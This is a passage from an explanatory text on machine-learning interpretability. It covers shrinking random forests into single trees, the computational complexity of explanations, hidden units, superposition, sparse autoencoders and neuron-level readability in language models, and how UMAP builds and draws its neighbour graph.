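As with the majority vote, a single tree that reproduces the breast cancer forest is dozens of times larger than the forest. By contrast, the ten trees in the pulsar forest repeat one another so much that a single tree with fewer than half as many leaves makes exactly the same predictions. When the researchers minimised the number of leaves instead of the depth, the average number of leaves in the single trees fell from 567 to 227, which is still more than four times the size of the forests.

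Many of these leaves are for inputs that never occur. The exact tree has to match the forest's vote even for a patient who is both male and pregnant. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every split that had no training example on one side. This reduced the average to 33 leaves, while average accuracy on test data barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%. The largest drop was on the breast cancer data, from 95.3% to 94.6%. A pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on unusual inputs, but the result shows that most of the complexity of these forests has little to do with the inputs they actually receive.

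These forests are tiny compared with the ones people use. Ten trees of eight leaves have at most 80 leaves, while the published forest of 500 trees discussed earlier has 512,000. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and their algorithm's running time grew exponentially with the number of input variables. They also built a faster version that still guarantees identical outputs but may not find the smallest tree. It handled a data set with 50 variables and over 130,000 examples in less than a minute.

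Larger ensembles usually require giving up exact agreement. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predicted household income from a US survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. Their ensemble was a boosted one, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, rather than a random forest. It had 500 trees and 32,000 rules, counting each path from a root to a leaf as a rule. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for in new data:

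- The full ensemble, with 32,000 rules, reached 0.55.
- Ten rules extracted from it reached 0.50.
- A single tree with four leaves reached 0.28.

The extraction method chooses which rules to keep and how many conditions to keep in each, and it gives each of these rules a weight. The user sets a limit on the total. On a data set about wind, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that.

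Ten rules predict nearly as well as 32,000, which is strong evidence that accurate predictions don't have to come from an unreadable model. The ten rules are weaker as an explanation of the ensemble, because Liu and colleagues fitted the weights to the respondents' incomes, not to the ensemble's predictions. The result is a new model made from parts of the old one, and even when the two make the same prediction, the ensemble may use different rules to reach it.

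A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate an opaque one. It raises the same difficulty, because it may imitate the outputs well while using different variables. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of replacing a forest of 500 trees with a single tree, a set of rules or a linear model. Using 67 real data sets and 11 simulations, they checked separately whether each replacement matched the forest's predictions and whether it used the same variables.

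No method was best at everything. A tree with a separate linear model in each leaf matched the forests' numerical predictions most closely on 23 of 28 data sets. It needs few splits, but that count leaves out the weights in the linear models. Another method searches the forest for its most typical tree. This tree best matched the variables the forest used, but it imitated numerical predictions comparatively badly and was sometimes very large, with 671 splits in one simulation. The most compact method builds a new tree to resemble the forest's trees. It needed only two to five splits in the classification simulations, but it was generally not the best predictor.

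In one simulation, an XOR task with 20 variables of which only two mattered, the set of surrogate rules that best matched the forest's predictions was a poor match for the variables the forest used. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement on predictions alone doesn't justify reading a surrogate's decisions as the forest's. A user who only wants to replace the forest can ignore this warning and test the replacement's accuracy, but the warning matters to a user who wants to know why the forest rejected a particular applicant.

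### The cost of finding a reason

Someone who needs to understand only one output doesn't have to shrink the whole forest. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies sufficient reasons, which are parts of the input that settle the output whatever the rest of the input is. Its example is a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 point. If this is a sufficient reason, nothing else about the paper could have saved it. A shorter sufficient reason is more informative because more of the input can vary without changing the output.

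The path through a decision tree is always a sufficient reason, but it may not be the shortest. For example, in the six-leaf tree for a majority vote of three, the path for the answers yes, no and yes contains all three answers. The first and third are enough, because two yeses make a majority whatever the second answer is.

Computer scientists measure how hard it is to find a reason by how fast the running time grows with the size of the model. A problem counts as easy if it can be solved in "polynomial time", meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method finds one in every case. Barceló and colleagues proved how hard it is to find a reason for three kinds of model, including neural networks of ReLU units. *What makes an Ensemble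 (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) gives the remaining results for forests, drawing partly on earlier work.

| Task | Linear classifier | Single tree | Forest | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether one of a given length exists | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete | Σ2p-complete |
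| Decide whether a given number of changes can flip the output | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |

To check a proposed reason in a single tree, we look at the leaves an input could still reach and see whether they all hold the same output. Listing each tree's reachable leaves is just as easy in a forest, but it is hard to determine which leaves of different trees a single input can reach together, and whether any such combination changes the vote. This makes the check coNP-complete, which means that one counterexample quickly disproves a reason, but no known method quickly confirms one in every case. Finding a shortest reason is harder still, in the class Σ2p, a level above NP, because the search has to go through many candidates and each may need a hard check.

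By this measure, forests are no easier to explain than neural networks, although every test in a forest has a plain meaning. Single trees don't fully deserve their A+ either, since finding a shortest reason is harder for a tree than for a linear classifier. But if some inputs are fixed, counting how many ways of filling in the rest would give a "yes" is easy for a tree and hard for a linear classifier. Barceló and colleagues show only that computing time agrees with some common opinions about which models are easy to interpret. They do not claim that it is the right measure of interpretability, which most definitions tie to human understanding.

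Bassan and colleagues also asked which feature of a forest causes the difficulty. Limiting every tree to some small fixed size does not remove it, so the voting must be responsible. Forests of one-question trees are an exception, because their vote is just a linear classifier. Limiting the number of trees does help with checking a reason and finding the smallest change, because an algorithm can then go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, which a computer can handle. A hundred trees with ten leaves each have 10^100 combinations, despite having only a third as many leaves. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want to compute explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones.

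These results concern the worst case, and ordinary forests may be much easier. In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) looked for reasons that stop being sufficient if any part is removed, even if a shorter reason exists. They proved that recognising such a reason is also hard. The task combines a coNP question (whether the reason is sufficient) with an NP question (whether every part of it is necessary). To find these reasons, they translated forests into logical formulas and used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. This worked for forests of common practical sizes, and on the vast majority of examples it significantly outperformed existing methods based on rules of thumb.

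A reason that a computer can find may still be of little use to a person. In the vote of 101 one-question trees, a shortest sufficient reason is easy to find, because any 51 of the variables on the winning side will do. If 60 variables are yes, there are nearly 15 billion such reasons. Someone who read one of these 51-item lists would learn less about the model than from being told that it counts the yeses.

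## Deep networks: hidden units with no assigned meaning

Every test in a random forest concerns a quantity that somebody measured. A deep network also starts from measured quantities, but after the first layer it calculates with hidden units, and the training examples do not specify what any of these should compute. *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that before deep learning, engineers designed the intermediate quantities by hand, which took decades for each task, and little of the work on speech could be reused for vision. Those quantities had meanings because a person had chosen them. Deep learning saves this labour by letting training determine the intermediate quantities. The designer picks only the general family they come from, for example by choosing the number of layers and the function each unit applies.

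Training adjusts a hidden layer only according to how that layer affects the output. *Representation Learning*, a later chapter of the same textbook, points out that the last layer is typically a linear classifier. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers towards quantities that a weighted sum can use to separate the classes. Two sets of hidden units that do this equally well have the same error, even if a person can interpret only one of them.

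### Concepts spread over many units

A network would be easiest to read if each concept had its own unit, with one unit active for cats and another for lorries. Twenty on/off units could then represent 20 concepts. If the units can be on in any combination, they have 1,048,576 possible patterns. In general, n units with k possible values each have kⁿ patterns. *Representation Learning* calls this a distributed representation, because each concept corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. A decision tree is at the other extreme, since each input activates exactly one leaf.

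Distributed representations also help a network handle cases it has not seen. Much of what it learns about cats carries over to dogs if the patterns for both include a unit for fur and a unit for the number of legs, whereas nothing would carry over if "cat" and "dog" were separate symbols. The chapter gives the example of a network that generates faces. Its designers took the pattern for a man with glasses, subtracted the pattern for a man without them and added the pattern for a woman without them. The network turned the result into pictures of women with glasses.

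A unit for fur is easy to read even though it serves many concepts, so a distributed representation can still have readable units. It need not have them, however. Suppose a layer has to pass on whether a photograph contains fur and whether it contains wheels, each as 0 or 1, and does so like this:

h1 = fur + wheels

h2 = fur − wheels

h1 is 1 for both a cat and a car, so someone who looked only at h1 would conclude that it mixes up cats and cars. The next layer can still recover fur exactly, as half of h1 plus half of h2. A ReLU would interfere with this by changing the car's h2 from −1 to 0, which is one reason why units might each represent a single concept.

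*Representation Learning* cites a 2015 study of image networks in which hidden units very often matched a label a person would naturally give, although the chapter adds that this is certainly not always so. Units that people can interpret may also matter less than they seem to. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted units from image networks. Deleting the units that responded to a single class, such as cats, did not change performance much.

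### Nonlinearity as a suspect

In a linear model, each input variable has a fixed effect whatever the values of the other variables. The philosopher John Zerilli (2022) calls a small linear model *fathomable* because a person can contemplate the whole of it at once. A large linear model is not fathomable, but he still calls it *intelligible* because its fixed effects let a person inspect it one term at a time. Deep networks are nonlinear, and he considers them neither fathomable nor intelligible.

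Søgaard replies that many nonlinear models are easy to understand. Small decision trees are nonlinear, and so is an income tax that starts above a threshold, which works much like a ReLU. He also imagines a small naive Bayes classifier with an extra rule that reports "confident" if the estimated probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 and "not confident" otherwise. The rule is easy to follow, but it makes the model nonlinear, so Zerilli's definitions would count the model as unintelligible.

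With a little work, a reader can also follow a short chain of nonlinear steps. In Søgaard's example, the first step turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second step multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The chain therefore returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. A long chain would be hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes that to its size.

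His examples show that nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque, but a network may still need it before size can make the network opaque. A network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units each and one output has more than two million weights. Without its ReLUs, it would become a linear model, as the XOR network would, and its two million weights would reduce to ten weights and a constant.

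With the ReLUs, the network is a patchwork of linear models. It stays linear as long as no ReLU switches between passing its sum through and returning 0. *Representation Learning* gives a formula for the largest number of regions into which n such units can divide the space of d inputs:

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

Here C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Ten units and two inputs give at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. A hundred units and 20 inputs give up to about 7 × 10^20, and the effect of an input variable can differ from one region to the next. A term then has no single effect, so Zerilli is right that inspecting one term at a time stops working. But when there are only three regions, as in Søgaard's chain, a reader can list them all.

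### Small changes across many pixels

Engineers deliberately chose units that are close to linear. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, ReLUs keep many of the properties that make linear models easy to train. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks built this way are too linear, which makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. A common suspicion at the time was that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused such failures. In the paper's best-known case, a network labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small to see.

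The argument is easiest to follow for a fully linear model. Suppose it scores a photograph by multiplying each brightness value by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and an attacker may change each value by only one level, which nobody would notice. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, so each change raises the score by 0.001. Random changes would mostly cancel, and their typical total would grow only with the square root of their number.

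| Brightness values in the image | Change in score, coordinated | Typical change in score, random |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (a small grey digit) | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 150,528 (a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels) | 151 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The change to each pixel is the same size in every row, and only the number of pixels grows. This also explains why a network can handle random noise well but fail on a coordinated change of the same strength.

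For a deep network, the attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the error. This method treats the network as linear near the photograph, and its success is evidence that the network is roughly linear over that distance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also tried a kind of network with more strongly nonlinear units, which gave its wrong answers much lower confidence scores.

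Near-linearity around one photograph does little to help a person understand the network. The linear model that fits near the panda has 150,528 weights, and another photograph may need a different set. Even for the panda alone, the label "gibbon" results from a great many contributions, each far too small to notice. Søgaard also mentions that networks are often nearly linear in practice but still seem opaque, which supports his view that nonlinearity does not cause their opacity.

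### Variables that nobody defined

Boge argues that networks are hard to inspect because their internal parts have no assigned meaning. He compares a network with the equation for a damped oscillator, in which one symbol stands for position, another for friction and another for frequency. A chemist can use the same equation for a concentration that oscillates around a baseline, and each symbol then gets a new meaning. In a network, only the inputs and outputs get new meanings in this way. The weights and biases are just numbers that training adjusts. Boge doubts that any scientist would even try to work out what each unit represents in a network with hundreds or thousands of them.

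Søgaard answers that scientists often use latent variables, which nobody observes directly, for example to establish that black holes exist or to detect bias in medical diagnoses. They also routinely combine several measurements into one. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no harder to understand than mass, and a small decision tree would stay readable if one of its tests were about mass. If a hidden unit combines thousands of inputs in a complicated way, Søgaard again attributes the difficulty to size.

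The comparison with mass is incomplete, because physicists defined mass before they put it into a model and can check it with scales, while nobody defined what a hidden unit means. Its meaning, if it has one, has to be discovered afterwards. In the XOR network this took a few minutes with a table of four rows. Boge considers a similar objection, that researchers have matched units in image networks to edges and colours. He replies that a model is a tool used by someone who understands it, so a network contains no internal model of the data until a scientist constructs one by interpreting it.

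Both positions allow that a scientist could work out what the hidden units mean. The lack of an assigned meaning would then be a temporary obstacle, and how serious it is depends on whether the units of large networks have meanings that people can find.

### More features than units

In the ideal case described in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each neuron of an image classifier responds to one feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons do this, but others are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

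One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units. This is superposition, and it works by giving each feature a direction instead of a unit. Suppose a layer has two units, which may take negative values, and has to represent five subjects of photographs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* also uses two neurons and five concepts. The subjects can sit at equal distances around a circle:

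| Photo contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bridge | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Piano | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tomato | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Ladder | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To test for a subject, the next layer multiplies the values of the two units by that subject's two numbers and adds the results. If the photo contains only a cat, the test for a cat gives 1, the tests for a bridge and a ladder give 0.31, and those for a piano and a tomato give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for the cat and 0 for the other four subjects. The two units distinguish five subjects without a mistake, but neither unit has a particular meaning. Unit 1, for example, is positive for cats, bridges and ladders.

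The scheme fails when certain subjects appear together. A photo with a cat and a piano produces the sum of their rows, (0.19, 0.59), which points in the same direction as the bridge's row. The tests then come out positive for a bridge and 0 for the cat and the piano. Five of the ten possible pairs fail this way.

That matters less when the subjects are rare. If each appears in 1% of photos, independently of the others, only about one photo in 1,000 contains two or more of them, so the network gains three extra features and makes very few mistakes. If each appears in half of all photos, 81% of photos contain at least two, and the scheme is useless. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active. It also works better in wide layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

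A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the example of fur and wheels, the units h1 and h2 are both polysemantic, although there are only two features and two units. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways this can happen. The difference matters to anyone trying to read the network because a change of axes recovers fur and wheels perfectly, whereas with five subjects in two units, some photos are ambiguous whatever the reader does.

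### Pulling the features apart

If features are directions, a researcher can try to find the directions and read those instead of the units. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's internal values. It has many more units than the layer it studies and does three things:

- It computes a strength for each of its candidate features, using a weighted sum of the layer's values and a ReLU.
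- It tries to rebuild the layer's values by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength.
- In training, it pays a penalty for the error of the reconstruction and another for the total strength of the features.

The second penalty keeps most features at 0. A small set of active features then "explains" the layer's values for any given word, according to a 2024 Anthropic report in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

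A short explanation can be wrong. An autoencoder could represent the photo with a cat and a piano as a cat and a piano with strength 1 each, for a total of 2, or as a bridge with strength 0.62. Both rebuild the two values exactly, but the bridge has the lower penalty even though it isn't in the photo.

Researchers have tested these tools mostly on language models, networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. One test replaces a layer's values with their reconstruction and measures how much worse the predictions get. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this for GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. The predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed a good deal of what GPT-4 used. Even a low reconstruction error would not show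 that the features include everything important. *Representation Learning* shows a robot's autoencoder that rebuilt the scene but left out a ping-pong ball that was central to the task, because the ball covered too few pixels to affect the error much.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the features are useful on 113 data sets, where a classifier has to detect some property of a text from a model's internal values. Classifiers built on autoencoder features outperformed simpler methods on some data sets, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey from September 2026, reports similarly disappointing results in lie detection. It adds that different teams got different features from the same model,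 and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text.

Sparse autoencoders find features even in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The usual summary scores for these features, including automated ratings of how easy they are to describe, are broadly similar to those for trained models. This may be because text itself consists of many rarely active features, which a random network passes on in mixed form. A good average score is therefore not evidence that features reflect what a model has learned, although some features of trained models clearly do.

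Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another. Researchers replace parts of a model with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, run one prompt through it, and draw a graph of which features raised or lowered which others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence for that graph, because the intervention changed the original model's answer as expected from the graph. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small part of what the model did.

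### The neurons looked at again

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits directly through neurons and found them as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. This weakened the case for autoencoders, because training a second network had not made the explanations shorter.

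Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, went further and argued that most neurons had been readable all along. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, had helped make the opposite case years earlier. The essay returns to the neuron for cats and cars and finds that both have a V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to other things with that shape, as it should if that description is right. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

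Cammarata's main estimate comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model whose neurons can take positive and negative values. Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" early in training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another case, a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of code in web addresses and to some Bengali. The code and the Bengali were also "pr" words once decoded and translated.

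Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak responses and what one counts as a single thing. Because the count is by poles, a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

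The 90% cannot be compared directly with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, because the two figures come from different models and measures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. The 1.7% was for an early model called GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning. But the standard of judgement also changed, so the rise does not reflect better tools alone.

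A person who looks long enough can find a common theme in almost any list, so a description of a neuron should also predict something new. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second AI model, given only a neuron's description, judged whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom related to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its responses with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The result applies to strong responses, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

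*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributed to answers about password-cracking software and about the Gospels, two seemingly unrelated topics. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, as part of the program name John the Ripper and as the name of the fourth Gospel's author. An automated description based on what activates the neuron had not mentioned John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

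This figure covers only what a neuron contributes at one moment, so the neuron may still do different jobs on different occasions. For someone tracing a single output, the contribution at that moment is often what matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the neurons' meanings are accurate enough to be useful, but a neuron for a subject does not capture everything the model represents about it.

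### Hundreds of thousands of readable parts

Even if every neuron in a language model had a short, accurate label, someone who asked why the model produced a certain token would still have a lot to read. Tigges and colleagues found that for each token they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by only 2.9%. Their count left out a part of the model that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai (2026) included that part in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the share of neurons kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%.

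The same post applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Because the largest has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining one token would then mean reading 286,000 labels, which would take ten working weeks at five seconds each. The increase was much smaller in some other families, for example from 121,000 to 170,000 in Granite, but the number did not fall in any family of ordinary, fully connected models.

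Labels also leave out how neurons work together, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Even in the XOR network, you can't work out the output just from knowing that one unit counts the switches that are on and the other detects when both are, because the output also depends on the weights that combine them. Nanda raises a similar worry in the Hindustan Times, that a seemingly harmless neuron for pointed objects might combine with a neuron for socks as part of a dangerous plan that neither label would suggest.

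Shone and Dunlap found a milder version of the problem in how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could recognize the topic from them, but no single neuron was the reason for the answer.

A circuit includes only the neurons and connections that matter most for one prompt. It is the counterpart of the path through a decision tree, but unlike that path it is not exact, because it leaves out whatever the researcher judged too weak to include. To explain the network's behavior on more than one prompt, a researcher has to state what many circuits have in common, and labels for individual neurons do not show this.

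## UMAP: coordinates with no assigned meaning

UMAP's output is two coordinates for each item, neither with an assigned meaning, whereas in a deep network the variables with no assigned meaning lie between an input and an output that people understand. UMAP first builds a graph that links neighbouring items, and this stage loses much of what a biologist might hope to see in the final picture.

### Building the graph

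UMAP works from the distances between items, by default the ordinary straight-line distance extended to as many measurements as the data has. For each point, the algorithm finds the k nearest other points. The user sets k through the hyperparameter n_neighbors, whose default is 15. The algorithm links the point to each of these neighbours and gives a link of length d the following weight, as McInnes and colleagues define it:

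weight = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

Here ρ (rho) is the distance from the point to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour always has a weight of 1. For each point, the algorithm searches for the scale σ (sigma) that makes the point's k weights add up to the base-2 logarithm of k, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. McInnes and colleagues chose this total by experiment rather than deriving it from their theory.

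Suppose k is 3 and a point has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3. The weights must add up to log2(3), or about 1.58. The nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, so the other two weights must add up to 0.58. The second neighbour is one unit further away than the first and the third is two units further, so if the second weight is w, the third is w². Solving w + w² = 0.58 gives weights of about 0.41 and 0.17. In a region ten times sparser, with neighbours at 10, 20 and 30, the extra distances are ten times as long, but σ is also ten times as large, so the weights are the same.

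| Distances to the three neighbours | ρ | σ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.13 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 11.3 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |
| 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 | 1,000 | 1.13 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |

The last row is an outlier a thousand units from everything else, yet its links are as strong as those of the other rows. Subtracting ρ removes the distance to the neighbourhood, and dividing by σ removes the neighbourhood's spread. Only the proportions between the distances in excess of ρ affect the weights.

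McInnes and colleagues designed UMAP on the assumption that data is spread evenly over a curved surface, or manifold. Real data rarely is, so UMAP rescales the distances around each point until the data appears evenly spread. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) compares this to printing the data on stretchy paper, cutting out a circle around each point that holds only its k neighbours, and stretching all the circles to the same size. If the sample was uneven for a reason, the stretching hides it. UMAP also assumes that the surface is locally connected, so it subtracts ρ, the distance to a point's nearest neighbour, from that point's distances to give it at least one link at full strength.

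The weights so far depend on direction. An outlier may have a cell in a dense group as its nearest neighbour, while that cell has plenty of closer neighbours of its own. To get one weight per pair, the algorithm puts all the weights in a matrix A and computes

A + Aᵀ − A∘Aᵀ

where Aᵀ is the same matrix with the directions swapped and ∘ multiplies the two entry by entry. For a single pair, this means adding the two weights and subtracting their product. Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51, and a weight in one direction only stays as it is. If the weights were the probabilities of two independent links, the result would be the probability that at least one of them exists. A weight of 1 in either direction always gives 1, so the outlier remains fully linked to its nearest neighbour, however little the two have in common.

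### What the graph leaves out

Because the dense and sparse neighbourhoods have the same weights, a map drawn from those weights cannot show which is which. The size of a cluster therefore tends to depend more on how many points it has than on how much those points differ. McInnes and colleagues acknowledge this in a passage that the Topos Institute post quotes, where they say UMAP would try to put a very loose region and a very dense one "on an even footing".

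UMAP's *Better Preserving Local Density with DensMAP* shows the effect on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. DensMAP is a variant of UMAP that estimates the local density of the data and includes it in the layout. Both maps show the same groups of digits, but with DensMAP the 1s shrink to a narrow, dense stripe, while the 0s and 2s spread out. Handwritten 1s differ mainly in slant, whereas 0s can be rounder, narrower, taller or shorter. The ordinary map got the relative sizes of the groups wrong. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, by Jeon, Park and colleagues, shows the same fault with data that was already two-dimensional.

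UMAP loses the width of gaps between groups in a similar way. If eight items lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and at 7, 8, 9, 10, again with k = 3, each item's three nearest neighbours are the other members of its own group, so no link crosses the gap. Moving the second group to 403, 404, 405, 406 would leave every item with the same neighbours at the same distances, so the graph would be identical. In the algorithm as McInnes and colleagues describe it, the later steps use only the graph, so a reader cannot tell from the empty space on the map whether the gap was 4 units or 400.

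McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP rests on the axiom that local distances matter more than long ones, and that it may be the wrong choice for someone mainly interested in the overall arrangement. However, UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists meaningful distances between clusters among the method's goals. The graph can support that goal only where chains of links connect the clusters. If cluster A has links to B and B to C, but A has none to C, the links give some basis for putting B in the middle.

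The graph also omits the input variables. Suppose two cells differ only in the activity of one gene, by 5 units, and two other cells differ by 1 unit in each of 25 genes. Both pairs have a Euclidean distance of 5, since the square root of 25 is 5, and UMAP uses only that distance. McInnes and colleagues say this is why UMAP has no equivalent of the loadings that connect a PCA axis to the measurements, and they recommend PCA or similar linear techniques when interpretability is critical.

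Researchers can try to recover the connection between input variables and coordinates afterwards. *MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to imitate a finished map, then uses existing methods to work out which input variables influence the network's output. As with the surrogates for forests, the variables that influence where the network places a cell may differ from those that influenced UMAP's placement.

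Some distance measures have a maximum, such as the Jaccard distance, which is 1 between two customers who have bought nothing in common. A customer who shares no purchases with anyone is at distance 1 from everybody, so the search returns k customers at random. Because they are all equally far away, d − ρ is 0 for each, and every link gets a weight of 1. According to the developers' FAQ, enough such points can pull the entire map together and destroy its structure. The software now cuts links at the maximum distance for the bounded measures it supports.

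### Drawing the graph

For the second stage, UMAP turns the distance d between two points on the map into a similarity:

q = 1 / (1 + a × d^(2b))

This is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The algorithm chooses a and b so that the curve imitates one that stays at 1 up to a distance called min_dist and then falls exponentially. The default min_dist is 0.1, which gives a ≈ 1.58 and b ≈ 0.89. The stated aim is to minimise this loss, where w is the weight of a pair in the graph:

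loss = −(sum over all pairs of w × log q + (1 − w) × log(1 − q))

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when q equals w. The first term falls as linked points move closer together, so it acts as an attraction. The second falls as points with weak links or none move apart, so it acts as a repulsion.

Ten thousand items form about 50 million pairs, almost all without a link, so the software uses a shortcut called negative sampling. In each round, it selects each link with a probability equal to its weight. It pulls the two ends of a selected link together, then picks random points from the whole data set (five by default) and pushes one end of the link away from each. The steps start large and shrink to zero by the last round.

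UMAP cannot fit the graph onto a plane without stretching some links. On a plane, at most three items can all be equally far from one another, while in data with 2,000 measurements per item, 2,001 can be. According to the UMAP documentation on clustering, the method can also create false tears in clusters, so a gap on the map may not exist in the data.

McInnes and colleagues call min_dist an "essentially aesthetic parameter". It doesn't affect the graph and only limits how tightly points can pack on the map. But people interpret the map's appearance. The UMAP documentation shows the effect of min_dist on 800 colours, each described by four numbers drawn from a uniform distribution, so any clumps among them are accidental. With min_dist at 0, the map emphasises small clumps and strings, and higher values soften them into more general shapes.

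The number of neighbours arguably does more to change what the map represents, because it changes the graph. In the same demonstration, a value of 2 breaks the colours into short chains and single points. At 20, the map shows fairly well how the colours relate. At 200, a quarter of the data, the broad division into blues, greens and reds is clear, but some colours are no longer next to their closest match. McInnes and colleagues recommend values between 5 and 50, but no value is correct for all purposes.

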